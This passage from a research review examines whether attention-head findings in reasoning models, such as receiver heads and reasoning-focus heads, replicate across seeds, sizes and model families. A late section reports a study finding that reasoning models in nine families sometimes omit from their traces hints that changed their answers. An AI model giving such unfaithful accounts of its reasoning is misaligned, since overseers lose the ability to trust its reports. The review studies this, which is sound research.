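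Timing was much more regular. Trott measured how strongly heads attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, at 16 points in training. Previous-token heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens in every size. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds at the same model size and 0.95 between sizes. But timing is weak evidence of what a head does. Attention to clarifying words rose during the same period, and any two curves that start low and climb at about the same time will correlate strongly. Researchers can't run this test on most reasoning models anyway, because developers seldom release checkpoints from pretraining.

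Heads that seem to do the same job in two models can have different causal effects. Rivière and Trott disabled heads by setting their query and key parameters to zero, then measured how well the model's internal representations matched human judgements of word meaning. The damage was about 30 times as large in the small model, which has 24 heads, as in the 410-million-parameter model, which has 384. They suggest that heads in the larger model overlap in function, so others can compensate when some are disabled. If so, a test that requires equal damage in both models would miss a shared mechanism when one model has backup heads.

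Counting any damage from removing heads as the same finding would be too lenient. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "universal heads" in the first or second layer of every Llama model studied and two Qwen models. Switching them off harms many unrelated tasks, and one in Llama-3.1-8B attends overwhelmingly to the start token. Removing heads can therefore damage two models in ways that aren't specific to reasoning. A useful causal comparison would test whether removing the heads damages the same ability in both models, and does so more than removing control heads.

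Researchers can also test for the same finding without any text, by comparing how heads relate to each other. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) measured how much the directions one head writes along overlap with those a later head reads from. If each head uses 64 directions and the two share exactly 10, with the rest at right angles, the score is 10. In a two-layer model, the score was large only for the pairs linking two previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The method compares heads within one model, but a researcher could look for the same relation in a second model without matching head numbers. To apply this test to receiver heads, researchers would first need to identify a partner head with this kind of overlap.

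### Matching heads between training runs

The most direct measurement of how well heads recur comes from Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations, with 2 to 12 layers. Most configurations had 50 training runs that differed only in their random seed, while the two 12-layer ones had 5 each. To find a head's counterpart in another run, they compared its attention patterns with those of every head in the same layer and kept the best match:

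$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_{h'}\left[\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\left(A_h(p),A^{(n)}_{h'}(p)\right)\right]$$

A_h(p) is the head's attention pattern on prompt p, written as one list of weights. The sum over n covers the other N − 1 runs, and h′ covers the heads in the same layer of run n. The main set P had 100 prompts. A stability of 1 means every other run has a head with an identical pattern.

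In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the end, and the dip was larger in deeper models. Allowing a match from any layer raised the scores only slightly, and most matches came from a similar depth. Training with AdamW, an optimizer that steadily shrinks the weights, made heads in the deeper models more stable and barely changed how well those models predicted text.

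A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret. Suppose two heads each put a weight of 0.6 on the first token and the other 0.4 on a single token that differs between the heads. The cosine similarity of their rows is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69, although they agree only on the attention sink. Choosing the best of several candidates raises the score further. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that taking the maximum of many comparisons produces apparent similarity even between unrelated networks, and that the inflation grows with the number of comparisons. They correct for this by shuffling the data to remove any real correspondence, repeating the whole search, and measuring how high the best match scores by chance.

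Bali and colleagues do not report such a baseline. Comparing a head's pattern on one prompt with the candidates' patterns on a different prompt of the same length could provide one, since this would keep the sink and the effects of position but remove agreement about the words. The perfect score in layer 1 may be weak evidence, because heads in the early and late layers resembled others in their own layer, and almost any candidate there might have matched well. Heads in the middle layers were the most distinctive, so a good match is harder to find there.

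The decline in the middle layers matters for reasoning models because Zhang and colleagues of Microsoft found most of their reasoning-focus heads there. Bali and colleagues also found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and a reasoning trace can have thousands. That trend can't be reliably extrapolated to 4,000 tokens, but it gives no reason to expect individual heads to be more stable in long traces. The residual stream varied less between runs than the heads did, which suggests that probes or feature directions may carry over better than claims about particular heads. However, the residual stream comparison used a different similarity measure, so the two sets of scores are not on the same scale.

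### Seeds as the baseline for comparing families

Variation between seeds shows how much two models can differ even when their design and training data are the same. A difference between Qwen and Llama is evidence of a difference between families only if it is larger than this variation. In the smallest Pythia, the key head is in a different layer about half the time when two seeds are compared. A researcher who mistook one of those seeds for a model from a different developer might report that the families organise this ability differently.

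Trott makes this comparison properly for timing. The correlation between model sizes was 0.95, which would be hard to interpret alone, but the correlation between seeds was 0.99, so size makes a small additional difference. Larger models also developed previous-token heads earlier and to a higher peak, a systematic pattern that random seeds would not produce.

This baseline is mostly missing for reasoning models. DeepSeek released one version of each distilled model, and few laboratories could afford to pretrain a large model repeatedly to measure the variation. A cheaper option is to repeat only the distillation, with the same base model and traces but a different random order of examples. That would measure the variation from the last stage of training, but it would probably understate the variation between complete training runs, since every copy would inherit the same heads from the base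 model.

### Shared teachers and base models

Models may show the same pattern because they share a base family or a teacher. If a pattern appears in the 7B Qwen, 14B Qwen and 8B Llama distilled from R1, it appears in three models, but they represent only two base families and one teacher. The table shows what comparing different pairs of models can distinguish.

| Pair of models | Base family | Reasoning training |
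|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Same | Same R1 traces |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Different | Same R1 traces |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B | Same | DeepSeek's and Alibaba's |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B | Different | DeepSeek's and Alibaba's |

Agreement between the last pair of models would be the most informative, although even these two may share some web training text, including text written by other models.

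If an attention-head finding comes from a Qwen model, replicating it in a second Qwen model adds less evidence than replicating it in a model from another family. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) mapped the heads responsible for eight functions in reasoning tasks and found similar distributions within each of the Llama, Qwen and Yi families, which it attributes to shared design and similar pretraining data. It also found some similarity between families, so shared lineage is not the only source of agreement.

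A stronger design would vary the base model and the teacher separately. Researchers could train a Qwen and a Llama base model on R1's traces, then train fresh copies of both on traces from an unrelated teacher. A pattern found only in the two models trained on R1's traces would suggest an effect of the teacher, while one found only in the two Qwen models would suggest an effect of the base model.

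### Agreement that comes from the text

Two models that read the same trace can also attend to the same sentences because of the trace itself. Bogdan and colleagues found that even randomly chosen heads within one model tended to attend to the same sentences, and the same influences can affect heads in different models.

Researchers who compare internal representations have met this problem before. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a case in which two random networks scored as more alike than two networks trained for the same task. Similar inputs tend to produce similar activations in almost any network, so both random networks reproduce the structure of the data. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) corrected for the similarity of the inputs, which reduced the score of two random image networks to 0.43, well below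 that of the trained pair used for comparison.

For attention, sentence position is an obvious factor to correct for. If two models' sentence scores have a correlation r with each other, and each has a correlation q with position, the partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of position, is

$$\frac{r-q^2}{1-q^2}$$

Hartman and colleagues found an agreement of 0.70 between a Qwen model and a Llama model before distillation. If each ranking had a correlation of 0.6 with position, the partial correlation controlling for position would be 0.34/0.64, or 0.53. At 0.8, it would be only 0.06/0.36, or 0.17. The 0.70 could therefore reflect substantial agreement about content or very little. Sentence length, punctuation and repeated words need similar treatment. An untrained model with the same architecture would be another control, because any agreement with it must come from the text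 and the network's design.

### Own and foreign traces

Giving both models the same trace removes differences in length and wording, but at least one of them is then reading text it did not write. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that this changes a model's internal state. They had five instruction-tuned models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured the entropy (uncertainty) of each model's predictions as it read every set of answers. Each model had the lowest entropy on its own text. The base model they tested did not show this effect. The effect was near zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

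G. and Lindsey also kept the model and the chat format fixed, and replaced the model's side of a conversation with another model's text. The directions in which its activations encoded uncertainty and surprise became nearly perpendicular to those for its own text. A probe trained on a model's own traces might therefore fail on another model's traces for reasons unrelated to reasoning. G. and Lindsey did not measure attention or use long reasoning traces. The effect on entropy grew with model size, so it may be modest in the models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters that most attention studies use.

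*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) found that models noticed alterations to other models' traces about as well as alterations to their own. This is compatible with the earlier finding, though it seems to point the other way. G. and Lindsey found that a model's explicit report that someone else had written the start of its answer relied on different internal signals than the drop in entropy did. So a model could process text it didn't write differently without being any worse at finding errors in it.

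Models can use reasoning traces written by other models. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B solved new problems using partial traces from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, though traces from its own family helped more. *CoT-X* (2025) also found better transfer within families among eight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models. But a model can benefit from another model's trace without using it in the same way. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) compared answers given immediately after part of a trace with answers given after further reasoning. When models had to answer AIME problems immediately, transfer depended largely on whether the answer was already in the text. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the competence of the model reading the trace mattered more.

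The problem affects Bogdan and colleagues' comparison of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with its base model. On the same traces, attention was more concentrated in the distilled model's receiver heads than in the base model's. But the distilled model had written those traces, so reasoning training is not the only possible explanation for the difference.

To tell whether a difference in attention comes from the model or the text, researchers should have each model read both its own trace and the other's. Suppose receiver heads give planning sentences 30 per cent of their attention when either model reads its own trace, and 20 per cent when it reads the other's. Researchers who used only model A's traces would conclude that A attends to plans more than B does, while those who had each model read only its own would find no difference. All four measurements together show that the models behave alike and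 that the ten-point gap depends on whether a model is reading its own trace.

### What a handful of families can establish

Even with clean comparisons, a few successes support only a weak general claim. Suppose that researchers draw n model families at random, and a pattern appears in all of them. If a share p of all families has the pattern, the chance of this result is pⁿ. The 95 per cent lower bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

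$$p_{\text{low}}=0.05^{1/n}$$

Finding the pattern in all three families tested does not rule out that only 37 per cent of families have it. If that were the share, three randomly chosen families would all show the pattern about one time in 20.

| Families tested, all with the pattern | 95% lower bound on the share of families |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 12 | 78% |
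| 29 | 90% |

A single failure lowers the bound considerably. Eleven successes in twelve give 66 per cent, and two in three give 14 per cent.

The models in real samples are rarely independent, so they support weaker conclusions than the table suggests. For the three R1 students in the earlier example, the lower bound is 22 per cent at best if they are counted by base family, since there are two, and 5 per cent if they are counted by teacher, since they share one. A rough rule from survey statistics estimates the effective number of independent models as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their results. Twelve models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, which lowers the bound from 78 to about 20 per cent.

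The model families studied are also not a random sample. Trott notes that the models available for study reflect research and commercial interests, not the range of possible models. Researchers also favour models that fit on their hardware and work with existing software, which leaves out many of the largest models and the newest hybrids. The model in which someone first noticed a pattern should not count as a test of it, and failed replications are less likely to be published. Some definitions guarantee that the finding will appear in every model, such as defining receiver heads as the top 1 per cent of a model's heads by kurtosis.

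A general claim can rest on an explanation of why training produces a mechanism, as well as on a count of the models that have it. Trott argues that induction heads are good candidates for a mechanism that many models share, because continuing a repeated sequence directly helps a model predict the next token. An equally clear explanation for receiver heads would justify more confidence than three successes alone. Researchers could also use it to predict which models should lack receiver heads, such as those trained only on short texts, and then check.

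## Results repeated across model families

Bogdan and colleagues repeated part of their study on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Both this model and their main model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, learned from R1's traces, so if a result appears in only one of them, learning from those traces is not enough to produce it.

### Receiver heads in the Llama model

The researchers used the same 10 mathematics problems, collected 10 correct and 10 incorrect traces, and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Planning and uncertainty-management sentences again had higher counterfactual importance than computation and fact-retrieval sentences. This is the most reliable of the repeated results because resampling doesn't use attention weights or require choosing heads.

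Some of the Llama model's heads again had much higher kurtosis than the rest. These heads attended more to planning, uncertainty-management and self-checking sentences than to fact retrieval and computation. All six pairwise differences between the first three types and the last two were significant (p ≤ 0.01). However, the differences looked smaller than in Qwen, and the 20 traces cover only ten problems.

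The pattern in Llama was clearest when Bogdan and colleagues averaged over 64 of the model's 1,024 heads (6.3 per cent), whereas for Qwen they had used 16 of 1,920 (0.8 per cent). Adding 48 lower-ranked heads made the pattern sharper, which suggests that many of Llama's heads attend more to the important sentences. If only a small specialised group did, the extra heads should have blurred the pattern. But averaging over more heads also strengthens any other effect they share, such as an effect of sentence position. Choosing the number of heads that gives the clearest result also makes a pattern look stronger than choosing it by a fixed rule would.

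The rise towards late layers seen in Qwen did not reappear. Bogdan and colleagues ran several other tests only on Qwen, including the ablation of receiver heads, the check that the same heads stand out on different problems, and the correlation between attention and influence.

### Reasoning models against their base models

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether reasoning training sharpens attention by running the Qwen model's traces through its base model. They chose the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis in each model and ranked the sentences by receiver-head score. The top-ranked sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model, and lower-ranked sentences received less.

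The loss among lower-ranked sentences suggests that the Qwen model moved attention from some sentences to others, rather than only away from the attention sink. If, for example, the sink's share had simply fallen from 80 per cent in the base model to 64 per cent in the reasoning model, the rest of the text would have received 36 per cent instead of 20, a 1.8-fold increase, and low-ranked sentences would have gained along with the others.

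The same test found no difference between R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. Bogdan and colleagues therefore call their conclusion "somewhat tenuous", but only in an appendix. In the introduction, they state without qualification that reasoning models narrow their attention more than base models do.

A model may attend differently to text it wrote itself, and the Llama result helps test whether this explains the Qwen gap. If the distilled Llama model was reading its own traces, it had the same advantage over its base model as the distilled Qwen model did, yet no gap appeared. Familiarity with the text is therefore unlikely to explain the Qwen result by itself, unless its effect depends on model size. Llama may show no gap because its base model already had sharply focused heads, or because distillation left its heads as diffuse as before. Comparing the scores of all four models would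 distinguish these explanations. Qwen and Llama also responded differently to GRPO in the work on newly active heads, so a difference between these families has some precedent.

### The legal-reasoning project

JeaniceK and colleagues applied the same methods to law instead of mathematics in a five-day training project, which they published on the forum LessWrong in 2026. Anthropic's Claude wrote 92 fictional criminal cases, and the models had to answer "guilty" or "innocent". Most of the analysis covers 18 ambiguous cases, in which each verdict came up at least three times in ten attempts. In one, police find 47 grams of cocaine in a man's apartment. The law presumes intent to sell above 28 grams, but he says he bought in bulk for his own use.

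In R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the sentences that changed the verdict most when replaced were generally recalled facts, not plans or expressions of doubt. JeaniceK and colleagues suggest that mathematics requires strict planning, whereas a verdict requires surveying the evidence. This is plausible, but the legal traces also contained many sentences that recalled facts. If half of all sentences recall facts, about half of the influential ones will too, even if no type is more influential than another. It would be better to compare the average influence of each type with the mathematics results.

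The project found a correlation of 0.23 between attention and influence, close to the 0.22 that Bogdan and colleagues found in Qwen, where 18 of 20 traces showed a positive correlation. But the project measured average attention and effects on the verdict, whereas Bogdan and colleagues measured attention in receiver heads and effects on later sentences.

The legal figure also seems to come from a 1.5B Qwen model, for which the project had five cases and 10 rollouts per sentence. With so few rollouts, the observed share of guilty verdicts has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, compared with up to 5 points for 100 rollouts. This noise weakens any observed correlation, so the true correlation could be stronger.

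The project also trained probes on R1-Distill-Llama-8B to predict which verdict the model would give if it had to stop after each sentence. A probe with its own attention step was right in up to 95 per cent of cases. Several other designs scored only 23 to 33 per cent, apparently because they always predicted the same verdict. If so, always predicting the other verdict would have scored 67 to 77 per cent. One linear probe, at 72 per cent, did no better than that baseline, but the attention probe clearly did. When JeaniceK and colleagues tried the probes on other kinds of judgement, the results were mixed to poor.

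The project's main weakness is that no single model received every test. The search for receiver heads used the 8B Llama, most of the resampling used the 70B Llama, and the attention figures apparently came from the small Qwen. JeaniceK and colleagues saw little overlap between the sentences that different methods ranked highly, but this could be due to differences between the models as much as between the methods. The project is most useful because a separate team confirmed that some heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B keep attending to a few sentences, even when the subject is not mathematics.

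### Why the layer results conflict

JeaniceK and colleagues found most of these heads in layers 19 to 31, the last 13 of the model's 32 layers. They describe this as consistent with the original study. The finding matches the original result for Qwen, but Bogdan and colleagues had looked for the same trend in this Llama model and not found it.

The results may conflict partly because the teams described their heads differently. The last 13 layers hold 41 per cent of all heads, so "most" could be only modestly more than expected by chance. JeaniceK and colleagues also highlighted the highest-scoring heads, which can cluster in late layers even if the typical head shows no trend. This cannot fully explain the conflict, because Bogdan and colleagues plotted every head, and a cluster of very high-scoring heads should have been visible.

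The texts also differed in subject and length. The trace in the cocaine case has about 27 sentences, while the Qwen model's mathematics traces averaged 144. If the researchers leave out pairs fewer than four sentences apart, the last scored sentence in a 27-sentence trace gets its score from a single later sentence, which makes the scores noisy. JeaniceK and colleagues describe counting attention from all later positions, so heads that favour recent text may have ranked higher than under the original rule. Running the same code on legal and mathematical traces from one model would show whether the subject or the method makes the difference.

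Evidence from a third model suggests that the location of receiver heads depends on the base model family. *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* found the receiver heads of Qwen3-4B-Thinking in the second half of the network. Late receiver heads have now appeared in two Qwen models, while the evidence for Llama is mixed. If the Qwen base models already have high-kurtosis heads in late layers, reasoning training did not create them.

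### How deep the "middle layers" are

Zhang and colleagues of Microsoft reported that reasoning-focus heads were concentrated in the middle layers of three R1 students. Because the models have different numbers of layers, a fair comparison needs relative depth. For layer ℓ of a model with L layers, numbered from 0, this is

$$\text{depth}=\frac{\ell}{L-1}$$

so the first layer is at 0 per cent and the last at 100.

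| Distilled model | Layers with most reasoning-focus heads | Total layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 8–16 | 32 | 26–52% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 12–20 | 28 | 44–74% |
| Qwen-7B | 14–22 | 28 | 52–81% |

The Llama range ends where the 7B Qwen range begins. The two Qwen ranges mostly overlap, but the three ranges together cover more than half of the network. In all three models, these heads are mostly away from the first and last layers, which is a much weaker finding than a common location would be.

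Steering experiments show a similar offset. To steer backtracking, Venhoff and colleagues chose layers at a depth of 39 per cent in the 8B Llama and 62 per cent in the 14B Qwen. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) displays attention from layers 7 to 18 of the Llama model, or 23 to 58 per cent of its depth, though the choice of layers for a figure is only weak evidence of an offset. It found that the first 32 answer tokens attended more to the model's own restatement of the question in correct solutions, and more to the original question in wrong ones.

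The heads could still do the same job at different depths. In Zhang and colleagues' patching experiment, information moved from the trace to the final answer at roughly the depth of the reasoning-focus heads. If this transfer happens early in Llama and late in Qwen, at the same depth as each model's own heads, that would be better evidence of a shared function than the label "middle layers" is.

Chen and colleagues plot attention from answer tokens moving forward through the trace at layer 22 of the 8B Llama, layer 21 of the 7B Qwen and layer 23 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The Llama layer is at a depth of 71 per cent, well past the range in the table. The two studies selected layers differently, which may explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues ranked heads by the share of attention they give to the trace, whereas Chen and colleagues concentrated on middle-to-late layers from the start. A head at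 layer 22 could rank low on Zhang and colleagues' measure if it follows the trace in order but gives most of its attention to tokens outside the trace.

### A model with a different teacher

Of Chen and colleagues' three main models, only Qwen3-4B-Thinking did not learn from R1's traces. According to Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, the 4B model learned from larger Qwen3 models, first by training on their written responses and then by learning to match their output probabilities on text it generated itself. The separately released Thinking version may have had further training. Including this model adds a second teacher to the study but not a third base family. All three models learned from a teacher's output, so the study does not show whether the pattern appears after reinforcement learning alone.

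For each of the three models, Chen and colleagues averaged the attention patterns of 100 correct GSM8K solutions and found a soft diagonal. But the human ratings that link an orderly pattern to correct answers cover only the 8B Llama, so the pattern may be just as common when the other two models are wrong.

Chen and colleagues also tested their steering method on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 94.6 to 95.2 per cent with their method and to 94.9 per cent with ordinary steering. The 0.3-point difference between the methods is about four problems. They did not test whether the attention pattern itself recurs in the larger model.

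In related work on newer models, *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) asked a Qwen and a Gemma model to count records in a long text. As the models listed the records in their reasoning traces, certain heads attended to the next record just before the model wrote it down. These heads moved forward in a similar way, but through the prompt instead of the trace. The study selected 128 heads in Qwen and 6 in Gemma, though in Gemma it considered only the layers that attend to the full text. The behavior may recur across models even when the number of heads behind it differs greatly.

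### Cross-family studies without reasoning traces

Studies of ordinary language models cover more families and show which results tend to repeat across them. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested retrieval heads in three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models had to extract eight kinds of fact from American companies' annual reports. For each kind, the researchers switched off the heads that mattered most and measured accuracy on all eight.

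Within each model, the damage spread broadly across the tasks. The tasks whose heads did the most damage differed between models, with one model's results explaining only 2 to 15 per cent of the variation in another's. The tasks most damaged were more consistent across models, with 18 to 59 per cent of the variation shared. This consistency may reflect the tasks more than the heads, since performance on questions with long or easily confused answers would probably be easy to disrupt in any model.

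In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) studied contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to reuse an earlier word when it doesn't fit. For example, after "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", "Tokyo" becomes more likely. Zheng and Shi searched Llama-3.1-8B for the 80 heads whose removal best restored the preference for the right answer. They ran the search separately for 19 kinds of relation, such as capitals, colours and body parts, and once for a mixture of them all.

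They then repeated the work on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In both models, 79 of the 80 heads from the mixed search also turned up in at least one of the separate searches, compared with 75 of 80 in Llama. Much of this overlap would be expected by chance. Nineteen random selections of 80 heads would together include about 63 of the 80 in Llama or Mistral, and about 70 in Qwen, which has fewer heads.

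A better measure is the overlap between the heads found by the mixed search and those found by searches limited to one family of relations. It averaged 40 heads in Llama, 41 in Mistral and 46 in Qwen, compared with 6 to 8 expected by chance. All three models therefore seem to have a core of heads that affects many relations, though Zheng and Shi did not match individual heads between models.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) gives the clearest warning against inferring an attention head's causal role from its attention pattern. Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. In one task, the models had to end a sentence about a gift with the recipient's name. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns and replaced the heads' outputs with averages. The table gives the change in accuracy in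 percentage points.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Attend to the recipient's name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Attend to the giver's name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Heads with the same attention pattern can be essential in one model and harmful in another. Pythia has the head that attends most selectively to the recipient's name, but removing it and four similar heads slightly improved accuracy. Xu attributes this to earlier layers having already computed the answer. Finding a diagonal attention pattern in a second family of reasoning models therefore does not establish that the heads producing it have the same function.

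Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same main group of heads with a similar effect, but one task appears to be an exception. When the models had to recall which of two people lived in which city, previous-token heads were the main group in both OLMo and OLMoE. Removing these heads lowered OLMo's accuracy by 32 points from 79 and OLMoE's by 38 points from 91, a drop of about 41 per cent in each. The two models share much of their design and training data, which could explain the match.

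### The wider reach of behavioral tests

Researchers can cover far more models when they study only what the models write. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Young added six kinds of hint to 498 multiple-choice questions, including hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. When a hint changed an answer, Young checked whether the reasoning trace acknowledged it. The 41,832 runs amount to seven per question for each model, which fits one run without a hint and one with each kind.

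The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so every family sometimes failed to mention a hint that had changed its answer. If the nine families were independent and randomly chosen, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at least 72 per cent of all families do this. Had only two families been tested and both shown the pattern, the lower bound would be 22 per cent. Because the rates differ by a factor of more than two, a study of one or two families could have given a very misleading estimate of how often traces acknowledge hints. The size of an attention effect may vary just as much, but nobody has measured one in this many reasoning models.

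### How much of the field the studies cover

Researchers have looked for receiver heads or reasoning-focus heads only in models with at most 14 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. The models distilled from R1 are also nearly two years old, and several of the newest models use different kinds of attention. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) studied four more recent Qwen and Gemma models, including Qwen3.5-9B, but these are also small, and it recorded attention in only five full-attention layers of each.

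Early evidence suggests that model size matters. On MATH-500, Zhang and colleagues found that a reasoning trace raised the full R1's accuracy by only about five percentage points, half the gain in the distilled models. On real users' requests, it raised the full model's performance very little. If a large model depends less on its trace, the heads that connect the answer to the trace may matter less too. Zhang and colleagues analysed attention only in the small models, and they caution that their findings may not apply to the full R1.

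The table lists what researchers have repeated and in which models. "R1" in the third column means that the model learned from R1's traces.

| Finding | Models | Base families and teachers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some heads return to a few sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen and Llama; R1 | Held, but less sharply in Llama |
| Receiver heads are more common in late layers | The same two, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen and Llama; R1 and larger Qwen3 models | Held in both Qwens; conflicting results in Llama |
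| The reasoning model focuses its attention more than its base model | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen and Llama; R1 | Held in Qwen only |
| Removing receiver heads does more damage than removing others | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen; R1 | Not repeated in a second model |
| Plans and doubts have the most influence on the answer | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Llama-8B on mathematics; R1-Distill-Llama-70B on law | Qwen and Llama; R1 | Held in mathematics; recalled facts led in law |
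| Reasoning-focus heads are in the middle layers | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.5B | Qwen and Llama; R1 | Held only loosely; earlier in Llama |
| Answer tokens move forward through the trace | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen and Llama; R1 and larger Qwen3 models | Held; human ratings link it to correct answers in Llama only |
| A shared core of heads drives contextual entrainment | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | Three families; no reasoning training | Held |
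| The same type of head drives a given task | Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, OLMoE 1B-7B | Two lineages; no reasoning training | Mostly failed |
| Traces omit hints that changed the answer | 12 reasoning models | Nine families; various | Held in all, at very different rates |
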